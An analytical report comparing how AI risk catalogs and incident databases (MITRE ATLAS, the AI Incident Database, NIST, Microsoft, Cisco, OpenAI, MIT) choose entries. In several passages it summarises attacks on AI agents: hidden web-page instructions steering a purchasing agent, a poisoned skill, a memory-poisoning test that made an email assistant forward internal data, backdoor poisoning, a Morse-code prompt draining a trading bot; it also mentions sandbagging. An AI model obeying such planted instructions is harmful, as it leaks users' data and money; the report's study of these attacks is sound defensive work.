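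Zenity also helped shape five techniques in the first update of 2026. One of them, the abuse of AI service interfaces, came from a case study of SesameOp, a backdoor that used OpenAI's Assistants API to receive commands. Another is "AI agent clickbait", in which a web page lures an agent into a harmful action. Zenity's example is a hypothetical company whose purchasing agent follows hidden instructions on a supplier's page.

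Zenity has much the same commercial interest in ATLAS as security vendors have in OWASP's list. It notes that buyers increasingly ask whether a product's detections map to ATLAS, and a company that helped write the techniques is well placed to say yes. MITRE's evidence requirement makes it harder for a vendor to promote an imaginary threat. But vendors still choose which attacks to study, and they will tend to choose those their products address.

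Agreement between the lists is also less informative because they share contributors. Zenity's Michael Bargury also helped review OWASP's Top 10 for agents. If both lists include agent memory poisoning, that is weaker confirmation than if two unconnected groups had each identified it.

The Secure AI project draws on a wider range of companies. Five of its sixteen members are banks: Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds, National Australia Bank and Standard Chartered. Others include the hospital operator HCA Healthcare and the manufacturer Siemens. These companies mostly buy security products, whereas OWASP's first sponsors all sold them. The members also include security vendors such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet. Banks have good reason to want a catalog of the attacks they face, but they may not want to publish the ones that succeeded.

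### The OpenClaw investigation

In early 2026, MITRE showed how quickly it could add new attacks. The target was OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act across a user's applications without constant supervision. MITRE (2026) published its investigation on February 9 and covered four cases:

- **January 25:** a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces exposed on the public internet. The researcher obtained stored credentials and gained full control of the container (an isolated environment) in which the agent ran.
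- **January 26:** researchers put a poisoned "skill", an add-on for the agent, in a public registry. They exploited weaknesses in the registry's software to make the skill look trustworthy, and it registered more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.
- **February 1:** a researcher showed that a single click on a malicious link could let an attacker take over the user's computer. This flaw has a CVE number, CVE-2026-25253.
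- **February 3:** researchers at HiddenLayer, one of OWASP's sponsors, showed that hidden instructions on a web page could put an agent under lasting remote control.

MITRE broke each case into techniques and looked for those that recurred. Prompt injection, the use of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration were among the most common. MITRE reported seven new techniques. The report came out 15 days after the earliest case and six days after the latest, and by then all four cases had their own ATLAS case studies. MITRE moved so fast that the report lists mitigations for three techniques, including escape from the agent's container to the host computer, as "Still Under Investigation".

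None of the four cases would have met ATT&CK's standard. MITRE calls them incidents, but researchers carried out all of them, and the report names no victim of a malicious attack. MITRE therefore graded most of the techniques as demonstrated.

The OpenClaw report graded two kinds of technique as realized: compromising the AI supply chain and sending data out through an agent's tools. Grades apply to techniques, not products, and these reflect attacks elsewhere. They do not mean that criminals had already attacked OpenClaw users in this way.

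MITRE also described the seven new techniques as "unique to OpenClaw". This is hard to reconcile with its statement that all the techniques had been demonstrated or realized elsewhere. If a method works against only one product, it is closer to a vulnerability than a technique, and a patch may make it obsolete.

Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, wrote that the team had deduced the "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". Four demonstrations by researchers in ten days cannot establish what real attackers rely on. The analysis is still useful to defenders, because a control that blocks a recurring technique can stop several of the demonstrated attacks.

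### Evidence and delay

The most direct criticism of ATLAS's approach comes from a report promoting Cisco's competing taxonomy. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) argues that ATLAS relies on "documented attacks rather than forward-looking scenarios" and finds gaps in its coverage of agents, harmful content and attacks that combine text with images or sound. The report's comparison table gives Cisco's taxonomy a "yes" on all seven dimensions. It gives ATLAS a "no" for multi-agent systems and tools, although MITRE had added Zenity's agent techniques three months earlier.

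The criticism also makes MITRE's standard sound stricter than it is, since a laboratory result is enough for the "feasible" grade.

ATLAS has been slow to cover some threats. OWASP's first list, in August 2023, included excessive agency. ATLAS had a technique for compromised plugins before September 2025, but according to Zenity, the agent techniques it added that month were its first. The comparison is inexact because OWASP only had to agree on a broad category, while MITRE had to describe particular methods. Still, a developer building an agent in 2024 would have found the broad warning more useful than no entry.

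Some threats may be missing from ATLAS for reasons other than the evidence rule. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon et al., 2025) collects 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from peer-reviewed papers. It reports several that ATLAS lacked, including ways to steal commercial language models through their public interfaces and leaks of data that a model has memorized. If researchers had already shown that these attacks work, MITRE could have admitted them as feasible, so their absence would mean that nobody had proposed them or that MITRE had not yet dealt with them.

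The number of missing threats is uncertain, however. ATLAS had 33 case studies by September 2025, so the 26 that Foundjem and colleagues used may come from an older version. They also had a language model extract the threats from research articles, and it may have counted variants of known techniques as new ones.

In return for the delay, users get entries they can check. A tester can follow an ATLAS case study step by step and try the same methods on another system. People would learn of possible attacks earlier from a catalog of untested scenarios, but they would spend time preparing for some that may never work.

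The OpenClaw cases suggest that the delay can now be very short when researchers are interested in a system. It is probably much longer for systems that few outsiders can examine, such as a bank's internal fraud detector. An attack on that detector may stay out of ATLAS until the bank decides to report it.

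## How events enter the incident databases

MITRE ATLAS can include an attack that has only been demonstrated in a laboratory. The AI Incident Database requires an event that harmed someone, or nearly did, and a public source that describes it. Its editors rely on published material from journalists, courts, regulators and companies, and they do not try to settle every disputed fact. An entry therefore means that a usable source has alleged a harm, but it does not prove that the harm occurred.

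### What counts as an incident

The database began in 2018 as a spreadsheet. McGregor (2026) explains in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that its founders did not call the entries accidents, failures or malfunctions because those words leave out intentional harm. For example, when a scammer clones a voice to steal money, the software works as the scammer intended.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), dated October 1, 2026, currently defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which "an AI system is implicated".

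"Alleged" lets editors list an event before any court has ruled on it. "Implicated" means that the AI system must be a cause of the harm, though not necessarily the main one. An event doesn't qualify if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. For example, if a company collects employees' data for an AI project and an ordinary access-control mistake exposes the data, the event is out of scope.

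An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. If a robot starts moving dangerously and a worker cuts the power, that is a near harm, but it usually isn't one if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. An attack that a system's own safeguards block will therefore rarely qualify, so the database contains little evidence of defenses that work.

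By default, Atherton and McGregor also exclude forecasts, benchmark failures, routine outages and demonstrations of attacks that hurt nobody. Editors can file some of this material as an "issue", meaning a hazard that has not yet led to a qualifying event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* reports that the category grew out of a backlog of submissions that taught something about AI risk but failed the test for incidents. These had piled up in the review queue by 2022, two years after the public launch. EchoLeak, which affected no customers, would be an issue under these rules. Most of the OpenClaw demonstrations that became ATLAS case studies probably would be too.

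### From submission to classification

Incident 1558 is a useful example to follow, because the editors' guide draws on it several times. On April 9, 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency bankruptcy motion that reportedly contained AI-generated legal errors. An article about the motion would go through these steps:

1. **Submission.** Anyone can fill in a web form with the article's address, title, author, dates and full text, and mark it as describing an incident or an issue.
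2. **Search for an existing record.** If the database already covers the motion, the editor attaches the article to that record as a further report. A later sanction or apology would go there too.
3. **Inclusion test.** The editor asks whether there is a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, a harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. Here the filing is what matters. Had a lawyer caught the errors in a private draft, the event would normally not qualify.
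4. **Writing the record.** The editor dates the incident to the day of filing, writes a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters, and tags the people and systems involved. The firm can go in as the deployer and the parties to the case as the harmed group. If nobody has disclosed which AI tool the lawyers used, the editor must not guess its developer.
5. **Publication.** After a final checklist, the incident gets a permanent number.
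6. **Classification.** Editors and outside researchers can then sort the incident into categories. The AI Incident Database's *Taxonomy Policy* favors schemes that are machine-readable and that researchers have already applied to incidents. MIT has a language model do the sorting for its own tracker.

Someone whose incident submission is rejected can look up the standard and argue with the editor about it, which a rejected OWASP contributor can't do. The standard leaves a lot to judgment. It requires harm beyond "ordinary friction" and lets editors depart from any rule that would make a record less accurate. One wrongly suspended account may meet the threshold, even though thousands of complaints about a chatbot outage don't.

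Incident numbers in the database had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). There are probably slightly fewer incidents than that, because editors retire duplicates. The database had collected 6,173 reports by May. Its permanent numbers resemble those of the CVE register, which *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) names as an inspiration.

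### How the other databases differ

| Database | What qualifies | Where entries come from | Who reviews them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Public submissions, mostly news articles | Human editors |
| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies related to AI, algorithms or automation | Public submissions | Human reviewers |
| OECD monitor | Harm to which an AI system has led, plus "hazards" that could plausibly lead to harm | Automated news collection | Language models |
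| AVID | Ways in which a model, dataset or system can fail, whether or not harm has followed | Volunteers and the public | Its maintainers |

AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and "takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis". It also includes controversies, so its scope is wider than that definition suggests. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined six AIAAIC entries from 2024 and doubted that three of them would count as incidents under every common definition. One of the three was about Adobe training its Firefly image generator on competitors' images, and another was about scientific journals publishing papers with AI-generated introductions.

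The OECD counts an event as an incident only if an AI system has led, directly or indirectly, to harm, so a near miss can only be a hazard. Its monitor takes clusters of news articles from the Event Registry service, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated material. Each entry includes an AI-generated explanation. For example, the monitor labels an article on AI's potential for espionage and disinformation a hazard because the harm is plausible but has not occurred. An editor at the AI Incident Database would look for a specific event, which that article does not describe.

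Automation makes the OECD's collection much bigger. In November 2026 the OECD website listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, but many entries overlap. The software works in four-day windows, so an article that appears a week after the first reports can become a separate incident.

For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged US users to harm themselves or failed to discourage them. For 2025, the OECD monitor returned 77 matches, but only three individual cases were left after the team removed duplicates and articles about general trends. The AI Incident Database returned 12 matches, of which six were individual cases and the rest were safety tests and composite accounts. The raw totals therefore make it look as if the OECD monitor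 recorded far more of these harms, when it recorded half as many.

Agarwal and Nene left AVID out of their comparison because it lists weaknesses, so it contains no events to count.

### Six filters

Most harmful events probably never reach any of these databases. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event has to pass:

1. **Detection:** the harm occurs and someone is able to notice it.
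2. **Attribution:** someone recognizes it as a failure of AI.
3. **Recording:** someone makes a record, and the record survives.
4. **Disclosure:** the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. **Capture:** the database picks up the report.
6. **Scope:** the report fits the database's definition.

Because an event has to pass all six, the pass rates multiply. Suppose two harms each happen 10,000 times in a year: a driverless car injures someone in an English-speaking city, and a bank wrongly refuses someone a loan because of its scoring model, in a country that English-language media seldom cover. The rates in this table are invented for illustration.

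| Filter | Car injuries: pass rate | Car injuries: left | Loan refusals: pass rate | Loan refusals: left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | | 10,000 | | 10,000 |
| Detection | 90% | 9,000 | 50% | 5,000 |
| Attribution | 90% | 8,100 | 20% | 1,000 |
| Recording | 80% | 6,480 | 50% | 500 |
| Disclosure | 50% | 3,240 | 20% | 100 |
| Capture | 25% | 810 | 10% | 10 |
| Scope | 90% | 729 | 80% | 8 |

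The database contains 729 car injuries and 8 loan refusals, a ratio of about 91 to 1, although the two harms are equally common. No single filter passes car injuries at more than 4.5 times the rate of loan refusals. The largest gap is at attribution, because a refused applicant knows about the refusal but may not know that a model made the decision. If a newspaper investigation raised the attribution rate for loans from 20% to 40%, the count would double to 16 even if the number of wrongful refusals stayed the same.

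Prompt injection incidents can be missed at the same early stages. If a hidden instruction makes an assistant forward a company's emails, the company may not notice, or may log the event as an ordinary data leak. Two recent cases that reached the AI Incident Database left traces that outsiders could find. In one, somebody hid a prompt in a petition to a Brazilian labor court, reportedly to manipulate an AI system called Galileu. In the other, a user of the social network X reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot transfer $200,000 in tokens.

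### Measured skews

Agarwal and Nene used data from May 5, 2024, when AIAAIC had 905 incidents and the AI Incident Database had 657. The United States accounted for 424 of AIAAIC's incidents (46.9%), Britain for 59 (6.5%) and China for 53 (5.9%). India had only 21, although it has roughly four times as many people as the United States. Some of the gap may reflect a real difference in how often incidents occur, since American companies adopted many of these systems early, but we can't tell how much from the counts.

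The AI Incident Database had no field for countries, so Agarwal and Nene counted the organizations that had deployed the systems. Tesla came first with 39 incidents (6%), followed by Facebook with 36, Google with 28, Amazon with 21, OpenAI with 20 and the robotaxi company Cruise with 12. Millions of people see or use these companies' products, and the companies' failures make news. Agarwal and Nene found little on critical infrastructure such as telecommunications and electricity supply. They accept that incidents there may be rarer, but a power company's failed forecasting model is also much less visible than a crashed car.

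The range of sources is narrow too. The Guardian supplied the most reports, with 143, followed by The Verge with 95 and The New York Times with 94. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined a later version of the database, with 962 incidents and 4,743 reports as of March 10, 2025, and found that the reports came almost exclusively from English-language media.

In Agarwal and Nene's data, four named people had submitted about half of the incidents, and Daniel Atherton, a co-author of the editors' guide, had submitted 149 of the 657. More people have contributed since then, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 123 named contributors in 2026.

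These habits also determine how many reports each incident has, which ranged from 1 to 58 in the 2025 data. Richards and colleagues found that a single prolific submitter had often added many of an incident's reports. One such submitter described stopping when new articles no longer added anything interesting, or when time ran out. The number of reports is therefore an unreliable measure of public attention. An incident with 30 reports may have caused more outrage than one with three, or its submitter may just have had more time.

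One editor's interests can also shift the totals. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, looked at the local press and worked backward through earlier cases. At least 13 of the 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026 have Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, in the title. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred. Still, the search recorded events that the international press had mostly ignored, and it suggests how many incidents a similar search might turn up in other small countries.

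### What companies keep to themselves

Suppose a company's AI assistant shows one customer another customer's records, and the company quietly fixes it. Nobody writes an article about it, so there is nothing to submit to a database. The company has good reason to stay quiet, because disclosure could bring lawsuits, drive customers away and point attackers to a weakness. Failures that developers catch before release are even harder for outsiders to see. In an earlier version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies reports from the AI Incident Database, only 2% of incidents occurred before deployment.

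The databases can record far fewer incidents than occur. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million conversations with US users in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. OpenAI had disclosed that around 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues combined this with OpenAI's figures on how often its models responded badly, and assumed that rival chatbots behave similarly.

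Those assumptions are rough, and the comparison is a little unfair because the database mostly records such conversations when someone dies or gets hurt. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, the database has fewer than one entry for every thousand of these conversations. Outsiders could make an estimate only because OpenAI chose to publish some of its numbers. As of May 2026, Google had not released the equivalent figure for Gemini.

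The AI Incident Database has tried to get companies to fill such gaps. In 2023 its editors began tagging official responses from the developers and deployers of the systems involved. Richards and colleagues checked the 163 reports with that tag and found that only five were official statements that a company had volunteered. The rest included quotations journalists had obtained and reactions from victims or politicians. Even those five gave almost no technical detail about what had gone wrong.

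McGregor told Bloomberg Government, in *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company in a sector for the harm done by the least responsible. That gives the industry a shared reason to report incidents. But an individual company may still do best if its competitors report and it doesn't, which is the usual argument for making reporting compulsory.

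### What mandatory reporting makes public

The new reporting laws send information mainly to governments. Under the EU AI Act, as Mengesha and colleagues describe it, providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class meant for the most capable models, report to the EU's AI Office. These reports can lead to investigations, but no rule requires the authorities to combine or publish them. The definition of a serious incident also leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

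California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is narrower. It applies to a handful of companies that develop frontier models, and covers catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Mengesha and colleagues note that it does not require public disclosure of incidents. It does require the state's Office of Emergency Services to produce an annual summary from 2027, but the information will be anonymized and aggregated, so readers may learn what kinds of incident companies have reported but not which product failed. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, is similarly limited. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports or even encouraged voluntary ones.

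These laws will probably add few reports about everyday LLM applications, the subject of OWASP's list. A shop's customer service chatbot that reveals someone's address is unlikely to be a high-risk system under the EU's rules, and the shop is not a frontier developer. Driverless cars are better covered because US regulators require companies to report crashes. Mengesha and colleagues class official crash filings as their strongest grade of evidence.

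### What a biased record can still prove

Atherton and McGregor, who help run the AI Incident Database, call it a selective record and caution that a country or sector without entries may still have incidents. They argue that the database is still useful because each entry documents an event, however many others are missing. The Air Canada case, for example, is enough to show that a customer service chatbot can cost its owner money.

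Mengesha and colleagues, including McGregor, extend this argument to numbers by treating the count of recorded incidents as a lower bound on the true amount of harm. That count could be too high, because some allegations may be false and the OECD monitor counts some events several times. On the duplicates, they argue that AI harms are so underreported that even an inflated count probably falls below the true total.

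That answer is convincing for common harms but weaker for rare ones, where a few duplicates or mistaken reports could push the count above the true number. The number of entries can also be a poor guide to the number of people affected. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that their 12 matches for 2025 represented between about 10,000 and 110,000 instances of harm. Nearly all of these came from two composite entries, one of which drew on OpenAI's own statement.

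Readers also can't rank harms from lower bounds alone. In the invented example, a reader of the database would know that there were at least 729 car injuries and at least 8 wrongful loan refusals, but not which harm was more common. To work that out, the reader would need some idea of the pass rates, and then of how many car journeys and loan applications there had been.

Comparing the same harm over time is safer because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, a stable bias cancels out between two periods if the measurement method stays the same. But the method changed in 2026. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July, up from the 109 that Atherton (2026) counted for the previous three months in *AI Incident Roundup*, and the Kosovo search alone could account for a third of the increase.

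## How government, company and academic authors choose their categories

At NIST, technology companies and universities, small teams of named authors read the research literature, attack their own systems or work out what a model could make possible. They then agree among themselves on what to include in their taxonomies, without holding an open vote or waiting for reports of harm.

### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

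NIST's report AI 100-2 lists attacks on AI systems. It covers adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit how these systems learn from data. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), drew on a literature review, conversations with experts and its authors' own research. Only two of the six authors worked for NIST. One came from Northeastern University, one from Britain's AI Security Institute and two from Cisco, a network equipment company that also sells AI security products. NIST's editorial review board approved the text.

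The report covers "the most widely studied and currently effective attacks", but its introduction sets no threshold for either condition. Its authors counted more than 11,354 papers on the subject posted to one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. According to Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, the report has just over 400 references, or about one for every 28 of those papers.

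Vassilev and colleagues exclude from their taxonomy failures that involve no attacker, such as ordinary inaccuracy. They also exclude conventional hacking of the computers that a model runs on, which they assign to existing cybersecurity taxonomies.

They classify each attack by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, the attacker's goal, the attacker's capabilities and the attacker's knowledge of the system. Suppose someone wants a car's vision system to misread stop signs. They slip photographs of stop signs with a yellow sticker into the training data, labeled as speed limit signs, and later put the same sticker on a real stop sign. NIST's scheme would sort this attack as follows:

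- **System:** predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, as opposed to generative AI.
- **Stage:** training, with a trigger added after deployment.
- **Goal:** an integrity violation, meaning that the system produces the result the attacker wants.
- **Capabilities:** control over some of the training data and over what the system later sees.
- **Knowledge:** possibly very little about the model itself.

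The result is "backdoor poisoning", which has the permanent code NISTAML.023.

NIST's index groups attacks by system type and then by goal, so an attack that serves several goals appears several times. The 2025 index has 36 lines but only 23 different attack codes, and prompt injection takes up four lines. Kiribuchi and colleagues, who work at Japan's AI Safety Institute, argue that such overlaps make the taxonomy harder for practitioners to use. They sorted attacks by technical method instead and got eleven types. By their account, two of these, code injection and adversarial fine-tuning (retraining a model to make it harmful), are missing from NIST's list. They relied heavily on the sources NIST had collected, so organizing much the same evidence differently can produce a very different list.

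Requiring attacks to be "widely studied" also favors those that are convenient to research. Vassilev and colleagues note that images suit attack research because small changes to pixels are easy to optimize mathematically. Many papers also assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its training data. This assumption is sensible for testing a defense against the worst case, but few criminals know that much. NIST therefore accepts evidence close to the lowest grade MITRE gives ATLAS techniques, which requires only a result in a research setting.

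### Drafts and comments

NIST took more than four years to turn its first draft into a final report. It published the draft in October 2019, and its cybersecurity center, NCCoE, collected comments. A new draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023), replaced it in March 2023 and stayed open for comment for almost seven months. Oprea and Vassilev asked the public about the latest attacks, defenses likely to last, new AI technologies and terms that needed standardizing. NIST's board approved the first final edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) on January 2, 2024.

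The next edition came out 14 months later. Nextgov/FCW's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) lists three main changes: an overview of how generative models learn, a discussion of open problems and the index of attacks. NIST says it also restructured the material on generative AI.

Readers can't easily tell which of these changes came from the public. The acknowledgments in the 2025 edition describe the comments and suggested references as "essential to improving the document" but don't link any particular change to a comment. Comments on AI 100-2 are subject to release under the US Freedom of Information Act, so an outsider could request a rejected suggestion, though that takes more effort than opening the public page where OWASP posted its 2024 candidates.

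NIST is now preparing a successor. Hamin (2026) and four co-authors, who also wrote the 2025 edition with a sixth author, published a draft on November 9, 2026, with comments due by December 18. The draft focuses on attacks on AI agents and gives them their own index, as NIST (2026) announced. The 2025 edition covered agent security in less than a page, when OWASP had already been warning about excessive agency for a year and a half.

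Small corrections can wait too. In June 2025, Vassilev and colleagues recorded an error on the page where the attack index begins, but left the correction for a future revision. Until then, developers who use the codes can find the error listed on the report's official page.

### The twelve generative AI risks

NIST's other list, AI 600-1, began with an October 2023 order from President Biden. The order told NIST to write a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to handling AI risks. NIST drew on a public working group of more than 2,500 people and released a draft in April 2024. It took comments by email and through a public docket until June 2 and published the final version in July (NIST, 2024).

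These are the twelve risks, in NIST's alphabetical order:

1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons information or capabilities.
2. Confabulation: false statements that a model presents with confidence.
3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content.
4. Data privacy.
5. Environmental impacts.
6. Harmful bias and homogenization.
7. Human-AI configuration: problems in how people relate to a system, such as trusting it too much.
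8. Information integrity: the spread of false or misleading material at scale.
9. Information security.
10. Intellectual property.
11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content.
12. Value chain and component integration: problems in models, data and software from other suppliers.

AI 600-1 comes closer than AI 100-2 to having a rule for which risks to include. It covers only risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and for which there is existing empirical evidence, and it leaves out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. The rule does not define how much evidence is enough. For example, the list includes information about building weapons, though in 2024 there was no public record of an attack that a language model had made possible.

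NIST cut the suggested actions from more than 400 in the draft to just over 200 in the final version. It also changed the category "toxicity, bias and homogenization" to "harmful bias and homogenization" and moved hateful content into the category for dangerous and violent material. The comments probably prompted some of these changes, since a list of 400 actions is likely to draw complaints. But the dates alone don't show which edits NIST would have made anyway.

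### What the White House can change

NIST also answers to the president. In July 2025, the White House told the agency in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from the Risk Management Framework. NIST says it is revising the framework.

The instruction applies directly only to the framework, but AI 600-1 is built around that framework. If NIST revised AI 600-1 along the same lines, the changes would affect three of its twelve risks: information integrity, environmental impacts, and harmful bias and homogenization. Confabulation might stay because it concerns a model's mistakes, which are closer to what OWASP means by misinformation.

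The president has influenced NIST's vocabulary as well. Croxton (2026) reported in *'Super Intelligence'* that in September 2026 Donald Trump was trying to rebrand AI as "super intelligence". NIST's topic page on AI, which dates from 2017 and still lists the Risk Management Framework, is now titled *Super intelligence*. The abstract of the November draft is almost the same as the 2025 abstract, except that "AI systems" has become "SI systems". The change does not alter any attack category, but it is awkward for a report that aims to give researchers and security teams a common language. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, and almost none would apply it to the spam filters and image classifiers that the taxonomy also covers.

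People who vote on OWASP's list may have commercial reasons for their choices, but no single official can tell them all what to leave out. The instruction to NIST was public, however, and American voters can hold the president responsible for it, which they can't do with a company's security team.

### Microsoft's failures and Cisco's threats

Companies can draw on evidence that outsiders never see. For *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (2025), Microsoft's AI red team began with failures it had found while attacking the company's own agents. It then asked other Microsoft groups, including researchers, the responsible AI office and the teams that build agents, to check and extend the list. Finally, it interviewed outside practitioners.

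The red team sorted the failures by whether they were security or safety failures, and by whether they were new with agents or older failures that agents make more likely or more damaging. For example, an attacker who impersonates one agent to deceive another exploits a new security failure. False output is an old safety failure that matters more once an agent can act on it.

In one red-team case study, testers built an email assistant with a memory and sent it a message that contained hidden instructions. The assistant stored the instructions, and when a later email arrived on a relevant subject, it forwarded internal information to the attacker. This worked in 40% of attempts. When the testers told the assistant to check its memory before replying, the success rate rose to more than 80%. An incident database would not include this test, because nobody was hurt, but the test shows developers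 that a harmless-looking change to an agent's instructions may double an attack's success rate.

Some entries in the taxonomy could not have come from such tests. One is "organizational knowledge loss", in which a company hands so much work to agents that its staff forget how to do it. This would take years to appear, so the entry more likely came from discussion or interviews. Readers generally can't tell which entries are based on failures in Microsoft products and which are predictions. A maturity label like the one MITRE uses for ATLAS would solve this without requiring Microsoft to reveal which product failed.

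In Cisco's framework, published in December 2025, Chang and colleagues set out to cover everything in one scheme, including attacks on AI systems, harmful content and risks from suppliers. The framework has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques, along with 25 categories of harmful content. It gives each objective and technique a code. For example, "direct prompt injection" is AITech-1.1, one of four techniques under the objective of goal hijacking. A fourth level covers the exact instructions and tools used in an attack, but Chang and colleagues don't count these because there are too many and they change too quickly.

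Five principles guided the framework's design. It should combine security with content harms, cover a system's whole life cycle, account for agents that work together, include images and sound as well as text, and serve readers from engineers to executives. These principles explain why the framework is broad, but none gives a reason to exclude a proposed technique. Chang and colleagues say they will add threats as new ones emerge or as theoretical ones materialize, so the framework can include attacks nobody has carried out.

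Breadth also suits Cisco commercially, because it sells many kinds of security product and benefits from a list on which every product addresses something. In the comparison table where Cisco's framework got a perfect score, NIST's taxonomy got a "yes" on only one of the seven dimensions, coverage of the AI life cycle, and a "partial" on the other six. Two of the NIST taxonomy's six authors had listed Cisco as their employer nine months earlier.

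The rating is fair on content harms, which NIST had left largely outside its scope. But Cisco chose the dimensions after deciding what its own framework should do, so that framework was almost guaranteed a perfect score. If NIST had chosen the dimensions, it might have included whether a framework cites published evidence for each attack.

### OpenAI's five tests

A laboratory that builds the most capable models has to decide which dangers justify holding a model back. OpenAI (2025), in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, tracks a category of risk only if it is "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". The framework explains each of these conditions:

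- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a chain of causes by which the capability would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** it can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** people could not already cause the harm at that scale or cost with tools from before frontier AI, such as those available in 2021.
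- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can undo it.

Three categories passed: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

Biological threats show how OpenAI's conditions apply. A model could plausibly guide someone with basic scientific training through steps that used to require an expert. OpenAI can test this with questions about laboratory work and by comparing what people achieve with and without the model. An epidemic could kill thousands, and nobody can recall a pathogen once it has spread. The harm would be "net new" if the person could not have caused it with a search engine and textbooks. Critics dispute this condition most often, since much of the information is already public, but OpenAI sets its threshold by whether a model lets more people use that information.

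OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of the framework, in December 2023, but dropped it in 2025, saying it would handle the risk through its usage policies, its rules for model behavior and its investigations of misuse. The five conditions may explain why. Persuasion is measurable, as OpenAI had already compared its models' arguments with those of people in an online debating forum, and a model could plausibly help to run a propaganda campaign. However, it is difficult to trace thousands of deaths to a set of messages, and people usually have time to answer propaganda before it does the most harm.

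The case against tracking persuasion is less clear under OpenAI's "net new" condition. Governments ran influence campaigns long before 2021, but they had to pay people to write the messages. The condition takes cost into account, so a model that made such a campaign a hundred times cheaper could meet it. A critic could also argue that a manipulated election is irremediable once the winner has taken office. The decision still requires judgment, but because the criteria are published, outsiders can say exactly where they disagree.

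OpenAI requires a tracked risk to be measurable, so if two dangers are equally serious and it can test for only one, it tracks only that one. It partly addresses this with a second group of "research categories", which it studies but does not yet track. One is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to this group in 2025. Readers who see only the three tracked categories might wrongly conclude that OpenAI considers nuclear threats less serious than cyberattacks.

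These conditions also explain why OpenAI's list differs so much from OWASP's. Prompt injection is first on OWASP's list but is not one of OpenAI's tracked categories. It is a way to misuse an application, and in most successful attacks a company would lose some data or money, which is far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. OWASP's readers want to know how to protect an application, while OpenAI uses its framework to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards before release.

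### The MIT AI Risk Repository

MIT's researchers didn't try to decide which risks are real. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected the risks that other authors had already named. They worked in these steps:

1. **Search.** They screened more than 17,000 records from academic databases, followed citations and asked experts for further documents.
2. **Selection.** They kept documents that proposed a framework or classification of AI risks, 43 in the first version.
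3. **Extraction.** They entered each risk as a separate row, with the original authors' description of it.
4. **Sorting by cause.** They recorded whether the source blamed a person or an AI system, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment.
5. **Sorting by domain.** They assigned each risk to one of seven domains, such as misinformation or privacy and security, and then to a subdomain.

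The two sorting schemes, by cause and by domain, are independent, so a reader can search for intentional harms across all domains or for privacy risks from any cause. Data poisoning, for example, is an intentional act by a person before deployment and falls under privacy and security. Bad advice from an airline's chatbot is an unintentional failure by an AI system after deployment and falls under misinformation.

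The team adapted these schemes from two published classifications, changing them until the extracted risks fitted. It has since added a 24th subdomain, for risks that arise when several AI systems interact. By the end of 2025 the repository held more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks, up from 777 risks in the first version.

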